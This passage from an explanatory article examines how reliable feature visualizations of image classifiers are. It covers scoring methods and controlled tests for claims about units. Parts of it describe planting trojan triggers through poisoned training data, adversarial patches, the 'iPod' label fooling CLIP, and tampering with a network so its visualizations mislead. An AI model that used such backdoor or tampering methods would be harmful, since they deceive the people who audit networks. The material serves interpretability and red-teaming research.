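The theorems are about the worst case. For every unit a person interprets correctly, another possible unit has the same extremes but would be interpreted wrongly. The theorems don't establish how often training produces each kind. In several experiments, people's predictions from synthetic images were well above chance, so the natural interpretation was right more often than not for the units tested.

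Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because one person's way of interpreting pictures can happen to suit a given network, though nobody can tell in advance whether it does. They also point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily produce. Estimating how often training produces them would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

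People's accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance in the test with less extreme photographs, which is the best evidence that the problem affects real networks. The two fur units would produce the same pattern, since a person could predict how they respond to an image with no fur or one full of it, but not to anything in between.

The theorems therefore undermine the idea that a picture alone can establish what a unit does, but the pictures are still useful. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them. A picture of fur, for example, is a good reason to test how the unit responds to fur, even if it can't show how much fur it takes to activate the unit. Networks from untrusted sources require more caution, because someone with access to a network can alter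 it so that its visualizations mislead while its answers on photographs stay almost the same.

### Automated scores

Several studies score visualizations automatically, but they use different definitions of faithfulness. In *IntActEval*, Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) define a faithful image as one that activates the target as much as possible. They plot the target's activation after each of 250 steps and use the area under the curve as the score.

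They compared five methods on seven convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the average activation of the last convolutional layer as the target. Plain activation maximization and a version that adds random noise at every step scored highest on all seven networks. The version with noise came first on five and the plain one on two. A method that combined random image changes with penalties on fine detail came last overall. Robust training made no significant difference to the scores. (One sentence in the paper's visual comparison gives the smoother methods the higher scores, but this contradicts its own results.)

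This ranking is nearly the reverse of what most people want from a visualization. It follows almost inevitably from the definition, because constraints usually weaken the response. By the same standard, Gathers and colleagues consider the most activating photographs less faithful than optimized images, even though photographs are the network's normal inputs.

The score depends on the speed of the search as well as the image it produces. Suppose one run has activations of 0, 4, 6 and 7 over three steps, and another has 0, 1, 3 and 7. The areas under their activation curves are 13.5 and 7.5, although both runs could end with the same image. The score is useful for comparing how efficiently methods raise a target's activation. The high scores for noisy images also show that networks respond to patterns people can't read, but not that those patterns matter when the network classifies a photograph.

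Fel and colleagues used three other scores to test MACO. They measured FID, the share of images that other classifiers label as intended, and plausibility, meaning how closely an image resembles photographs of its class. All three apply only to class logits.

Each score can favour a misleading image:

| Score | What it rewards | A misleading image that could score well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path similarity | Exciting the same units as photographs of the class | A realistic cow on grass, for a unit that detects only grass |
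| Area under the activation curve | Exciting the target quickly and strongly | Static that no photograph resembles |
| FID or plausibility | Resembling photographs | A realistic scene whose details come from a generator |
| Labels from other classifiers | Containing features that many networks recognize | An object that the network under study hardly relies on |

Path similarity comes closest to measuring whether the network behaves on a picture as it does on ordinary inputs. Labels from other classifiers are also useful because they can reveal a pattern that works on only one network. Neither can replace a direct test of the feature that a viewer claims to see.

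### Three checks to run

The activation range is the quickest thing to check. Researchers can record the target's activation on several thousand randomly chosen photographs, then report how often it was active, its 99th percentile and maximum activation, and its activation on the optimized image. If the target was active on none of 10,000 photographs, it probably responds to fewer than 3 in 10,000, and the optimized image shouldn't be used to support any claim about ordinary behaviour. If the target's activation on the optimized image is ten times its maximum on the photographs, the image shows a response that the network may never produce in use.

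How often a target is active doesn't determine how strongly a search can excite it, so both are worth reporting. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* found that, in a diffusion model, the image that excited one feature most strongly came from a stage of image generation at which that feature was active less often. The gap between photographs and optimized images also varies between networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that it was smaller in a robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one, and that some units in the robust network responded slightly more to a photograph than to their optimized image.

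Path similarity takes more work, but it can be estimated from a sample of comparisons. Geirhos and colleagues used a sample because they estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years of computing. Ten classes, with ten pictures and up to 50 photographs each, are a reasonable start. It makes sense to compute the score both unit by unit and with each channel averaged over its positions. Layers where s and d are almost equal should be left out, because dividing by a tiny difference makes the score meaningless.

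An internal channel has no class label, so the test can use photographs that strongly activate the channel in place of photographs from the same class, and randomly chosen photographs in place of those from different classes. Only the layers before the channel are relevant, because later layers don't affect its response.

The last check is how the target responds to photographs that contain different amounts of whatever the picture seems to show.

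*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) does a version of this check by eye. It places optimized images for a concept, such as one that contributes to the label "chain saw", beside the pieces of photographs that activate the concept most, and reports that the two match. Because it uses only these top pieces, the comparison can't show how the concept responds to weaker examples.

For a channel whose picture shows fur, one could collect photographs with no fur, a little, about half a frame and a full frame, and record the activation on each. The half-frame photographs alone would be enough to distinguish the two fur units in the earlier example, whose activations on them are 0.01 and 0.99. A second set, drawn at random from every part of the channel's activation range, could show whether the channel also responds to things other than fur. If some of the photographs that excite the channel show car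 bodies and no fur, the picture shows only part of what the channel detects. If the activation rises with the amount of fur in both sets, it is worth running a controlled experiment in which only the fur changes.

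## Turning an image into a tested claim about the network

An optimized image is usually compatible with several claims. The arm in Google's dumbbell images could mean that the network can't recognize a dumbbell without an arm, that an arm alone is enough to produce the label, or that an arm just adds to the evidence. Each claim predicts something different about photographs, so a test has to start by choosing one:

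1. Write down what the image seems to show.
2. Derive a prediction about ordinary photographs that played no part in suggesting the idea, and decide how large an effect would count as support.
3. Choose a control that differs from the test images only in the suspected cue.
4. Run the test on every photograph in the set.
5. Report the result even if the prediction fails, along with the number of other ideas tested.

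The last step matters because it is easy to get ideas from images, and testing many ideas carries the same risk as picking the best of many restarts. If someone tests 20 wrong ideas and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Silent channels don't need this kind of test because no training photograph activates them.

### Testing the dumbbell and the arm

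Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network gives the label "dumbbell" to 172 of 200 photographs of dumbbells with an arm in view (86%) and to 116 of 200 without one (58%). The gap is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. The network still labels most of the dumbbells correctly without an arm in view, which counts against the claim that it needs one.

The gap doesn't show that arms cause the better result, because photographs with arms may differ in other ways. More of them may come from gyms, for example, or show the dumbbell in the middle of the frame. Adding an arm to a photograph without one keeps everything else the same. A rolled towel of the same size, pasted in the same place, controls for the effect of pasting something in. A leg is a stricter control because it also has skin and muscle.

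| Starting photographs | Pasted object | Average change in "dumbbell" logit | Labelled "dumbbell" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 dumbbells, no person | None | | 58% |
| | Arm | +1.8 | 74% |
| | Leg | +0.9 | 66% |
| | Towel | −0.2 | 56% |
| 200 empty benches | None | | 0% |
| | Arm | +1.1 | 2% |
| | Leg | +0.6 | 1% |
| | Towel | 0.0 | 0% |

On the dumbbell photographs, the arm raised the logit by 0.9 more than the leg did. If this difference has a standard deviation of 2.5 across the 200 photographs, its margin of error is 1.96 × 2.5/√200, or about 0.35, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the towel had been the only control, the arm's effect would have appeared to be 2.0, but a leg also produces more than half of that increase.

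The bench photographs test whether an arm is enough to make the network choose the label "dumbbell". The arm raised the "dumbbell" logit, but other labels' logits were still so much higher that only 2% of the photographs were classified as "dumbbell". The conclusion would be that an arm helps this network recognize a dumbbell but is neither necessary nor, in most photographs, sufficient. A fair report would include both failed predictions.

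The reverse test is to erase arms from photographs that have them, with an equally large erased area of background as the control. The two tests can give different results, because a network might not use an arm beside a clearly visible dumbbell but depend on it when a hand covers the handle. Pasted arms can also look unnatural. Photographing the same dumbbell scene with and without a hand in it avoids this problem.

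### Pasting one photograph into another

Copy-and-paste tests can confirm associations that nobody would have guessed. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, looked for visible patches that would make a ResNet50 give a wrong label of their choice. They changed the internal numbers of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of changing pixels directly. The search looks for the change δ that minimizes

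E[J(paste(x, G(δ), t, l), y)] + R(δ),

where G(δ) is the patch that the altered generator draws, J is the classifier's cost for the chosen label y, and R penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The average runs over source photographs x, random transformations t and positions l, so a patch that works on only one photograph scores badly. Because the generator tends to draw object-like shapes, people can often describe the patches.

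Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained brightly coloured balls. This suggested that the network associates a bee plus coloured balls with "fly", but the patches could also have worked through faint patterns that people can't see. Casper and colleagues therefore tried pasting a photograph of a traffic light, which has coloured circles but didn't come from the generator, into photographs of bees. In one case, adding the traffic light changed the network's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

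This is good evidence that the association exists, but not that it is common. For most pairs of classes, including this one, the researchers tried up to ten natural images, then displayed the six source photographs, out of 50, in which the pasted image raised the target's probability most. The traffic light also hides part of the bee, and the network may be more likely to classify a partly hidden bee as a fly, whatever is hiding it. Pasting in a traffic light with its lamps painted grey would test whether the colours matter.

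The patches also depended on the source photographs. Those that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies. An ordinary feature visualization of the "fly" logit has no source photograph, so it can't show that a cue works only in combination with a bee. When Casper and colleagues tried feature visualization on a similar problem, getting the network to mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, they found no evidence that it suggested useful objects to paste.

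Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, automated the search for natural images to paste into other images. They compared generated patches with 265,457 natural images by their activations in a late layer of a ResNet-18. After excluding images that the network associated with the target label, they tested the 300 closest matches and kept the ten best.

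They did this for every ImageNet class, targeting the five labels that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% produced the target label on at least half of the source photographs, after subtracting how often the network gave that label without the patch. In a control, they screened pieces cut from photographs of the target class in the same way, and 10.4% succeeded, so the natural images found by the search were about two thirds as likely to work as these pieces.

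Switching between unrelated classes was much harder. Casper and colleagues tried to get ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related objects, and only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs. Copy-and-paste tests seem best at finding cues that change the network's output between classes it already treats as similar.

### Finding associations planted on purpose

Nobody has a list of the faults a tool should find in an ordinary network. The 2023 study solved this by planting 12 associations in a ResNet50. Security researchers call such associations trojans, and the cue that activates one is its trigger. To plant them, the study trained the network for two more passes through ImageNet with some images and labels altered, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

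| Kind of trigger | Example | Training images changed or relabelled for each | Success rate of the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | A smiley face produces "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing the image in the style of jaguar fur produces "vizsla", a dog breed | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork produces "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Nine tools each produced 100 images for every association, and people saw the ten that best achieved the tool's objective. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people shown the best tool's images were right 49% of the time. People did best on average when they saw images from all nine tools together, but not by a statistically significant margin.

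Feature visualization that built images from Fourier waves was among the worst methods for helping people find the trigger. A version that used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position did much better. Both versions targeted the same class logits, so whether people found the trigger depended heavily on how the search built the image. Visualizing the internal units most strongly linked to a label helped less than visualizing the label's logit.

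*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that produced one explanation for the failures. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered it, found that maximizing a logit tended to bring out the class's strongest ordinary features and hide the planted one. So a picture for "cicada" that shows wings and no fork is poor evidence that forks don't trigger the label.

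The competition also removed the multiple-choice options for four secret triggers, which made the task closer to looking for an unknown fault. All five entries found the spoon, four found the chair, three found the carrot, and three found the potted plant. Two entries found all four. As part of their methods, both compared the altered network with an unaltered one, which is seldom possible with a fault from ordinary training. No method has reliably helped people find the style triggers.

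Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, so real faults are probably harder to find. A good score shows that a tool can expose some known associations. Because there are only 12 of these associations, a poor score is weak evidence that the tool is useless.

### Asking people whether a cue belongs to the object

A cue that a network uses may be part of the object or merely accompany it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used crowd workers to determine which. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, it selected the five features in a robust network that contributed most to the label. Workers saw photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of them with the feature amplified. They compared these with examples of the class and said whether the cue was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

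Most workers placed the cue outside the main object for 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs, or 14%. Singla and Feizi call these features spurious and the others core. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 pairs were spurious. At least one of the five features was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers labelled the additional classes and completed about 140 tasks each, or about five answers per pair.

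The workers had based their judgments on only a few photographs, so the extension included a check of whether each feature highlighted the same thing in a larger set. It did for 96% of the core pairs but only 87% of the spurious ones. The larger set didn't support the first interpretation of 83 pairs labeled spurious. Background cues may vary more between photographs, or people may find them harder to identify.

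These labels combine a measurement of the network with a human judgment about the object. A feature can contribute strongly to "dumbbell" and highlight an arm when the hand or the metal bar might be what activates it. A more direct test is to add noise to the region highlighted by the heatmap and compare the loss of accuracy with that from equal noise elsewhere. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that have no particular location, such as a person's gender. The features come from a robust network, so an ordinary network may not use the same cues.

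### Curve detectors

A claim about a unit is more convincing when several kinds of evidence support it and each could have failed for a different reason. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten channels in layer 3b of GoogLeNet whose optimized images showed curves, each channel preferring a different orientation. The photographs that activated the channels most also contained curves. Both results concern only the strongest responses, so they share a weakness.

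The researchers therefore hand-sorted photographs from across one channel's activation range. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, while imperfect curves and other shapes became more common as activation fell. They also drew artificial curves and changed one property at a time. As a curve turned away from the channel's preferred orientation, the channel's response dropped and another channel's response rose. A detector for objects with a curved edge would probably not respond so regularly.

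The weights provided evidence that didn't depend on choosing images. Each channel received positive weights from detectors of lines and smaller curves, arranged along its preferred curve, and later layers combined the channels into detectors for circles and other rounded shapes. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), used this account to write the weights of curve detectors by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones.

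The case for curve detectors is the strongest I know of for any feature first noticed in an optimized image, but curves are unusually easy to test because a computer can draw one at any angle and radius. A dog's head can't be varied so simply, so a similar study of a later layer would require controlled photographs or a very good image editor.

### Units that respond to written words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that respond to a subject in many forms. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This led to the prediction that writing on an object could change the label CLIP gives it, even with the object in plain view.

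Sticking a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple changed CLIP's top label from "Granny Smith", at 85.6% probability, to "iPod", at 99.7%. In another test, a unit that responded to piggy banks also responded to strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle changed CLIP's label for the photograph to "piggy bank".

A blank piece of paper is an important control for the apple, because a white rectangle alone could look a little like an iPod. Paper with a different word on it would show whether CLIP's label changes with the word. Even with these controls, the test would show only that writing affects CLIP's answer, not that the particular unit is responsible, since the writing also affects many other units.

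### Generating photographs from a description

Recent methods automate parts of this procedure. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, group the photographs that activate a unit most, use CLIP to match each group with a phrase, and use an image generator to make new pictures from each phrase. They then measure the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. A phrase unrelated to the unit should score around 1%, if the generated pictures otherwise resemble the photographs.

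For one unit in a ResNet-18, the method produced the descriptions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of beards passed the threshold 26% of the time and pictures of curly coats 98%, so the second description is much better. But the generator probably produced whole dogs with curly coats, and the unit could respond to something else about those dogs. Pictures of the same breeds with smooth coats would be a good control.

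The average score for a ResNet-50 was 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival. However, the method discards phrases that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average, which almost guarantees a higher number. Without the verification step, the average was 73%. The 26% and 98% figures are more informative than the final average because they show that an idea failed.

Researchers can also mistakenly test a description against the generated image instead of the network. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use MACO to make an image of the six features that contribute most to a prediction, then use CLIP to find phrases for it, such as "whisker spots" for a cat. Their main scores measure how well the phrases match the generated images. On ResNet-50, the CLIP similarity was 0.227, slightly higher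 than the 0.205 for random phrases. They also report a test that inserts and deletes the image regions matching each phrase, which bears more directly on whether the network uses whisker spots.

### Changing the feature itself

The tests described so far mostly change the image and measure the response. Changing a unit or feature inside the network shows how later layers use it. Ji and colleagues found a unit in ResNet-50 that responded mainly to cats' eyes. When they removed it, accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives.

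*SALVE* applies this idea to sparse autoencoder features by changing the weights of the final layer. To suppress a feature, it replaces each weight w with

w × max(0, 1 − α|c|),

where c is the size of the feature's direction along the activation that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength. With α = 2, a weight with c = 0.3 shrinks to 40% of its value, and one with c = 0.5 or more disappears.

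In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, one feature responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, perhaps because churches have other recognizable parts. Accuracy for chain saws rose slightly. Neither the optimized images nor the most activating photographs could have shown which label relied on the feature.

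The edit isn't perfectly selective, because shrinking a weight weakens everything its activation carries. If several features share that activation through superposition, some of the effect may come from features other than the target. Suppressing random directions of the same size would be a useful control.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn an internal change back into a picture. They change only the patches of a photograph where the feature is most active, which together account for at least 80% of its total activation. In each of these patches, they replace the activations h with

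h + (γ − 1)zw,

where z is the feature's value, w is its direction and γ sets the new strength. If z is 2, setting γ to 0 subtracts 2w and setting it to 3 adds 4w. They add only this difference, rather than the autoencoder's full reconstruction, so its other errors stay out of the result. A decoder then draws an image from the altered activations.

The photographs that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, so the feature may have been responding to the tail's colour, its pose or birds in flight. Altering a photograph to increase the feature's activation made the tail whiter. To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar new photographs would activate a feature more. On a dataset of North American birds, using features from DINOv3, the language model chose correctly 66.3% of the time when given strongly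 activating photographs. Adding weakly activating photographs raised this to 73.0%, and adding the altered ones raised it to 74.8%.

The altered pictures helped in seven of eight comparisons of this kind, but only by a point or two. They slightly lowered accuracy for DINOv3 on ImageNet. On the bird photographs, adding ordinary photographs without the feature helped more, and doing so doesn't require a decoder.

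Editing the picture moved the monitored feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for features of individual patches, and 87.0% of the time for features that summarize the whole image. Anyone using this method should therefore run each altered picture back through the network and discard it if the feature moved the wrong way.

### Choosing a test for the claim

The right test depends on which part of the claim is in doubt.

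| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs with and without the cue | How strongly the label and the cue go together in ordinary use | Whether the cue causes the label |
| Pasting or erasing the cue, with a control | That the cue changes the answer in these images | How often this matters in ordinary use |
| Planted associations | Whether a tool helps people find a known fault | Whether it finds weaker faults from ordinary training |
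| People's labels for cues | Whether people consider the cue part of the object | Whether that cue activates the feature |
| Pictures generated from a description | Whether pictures of this kind activate the unit | Which part of each picture is responsible |
| Changing a feature inside the network | How the feature affects the answer | What in a photograph activates it |

Showing that arms raise the "dumbbell" logit through one feature requires combining these tests. Pasting in an arm should activate the feature, and strengthening the feature should raise the logit. The decisive test is to paste in the arm while holding the feature at its earlier value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arm normally raises the logit by 1.8 but by only 0.5 when the feature can't change. About 72% of the effect then depends on that feature. If the logit still rises by 1.7, the arm affects the label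 mostly through other parts of the network, even if the feature's picture clearly shows an arm.
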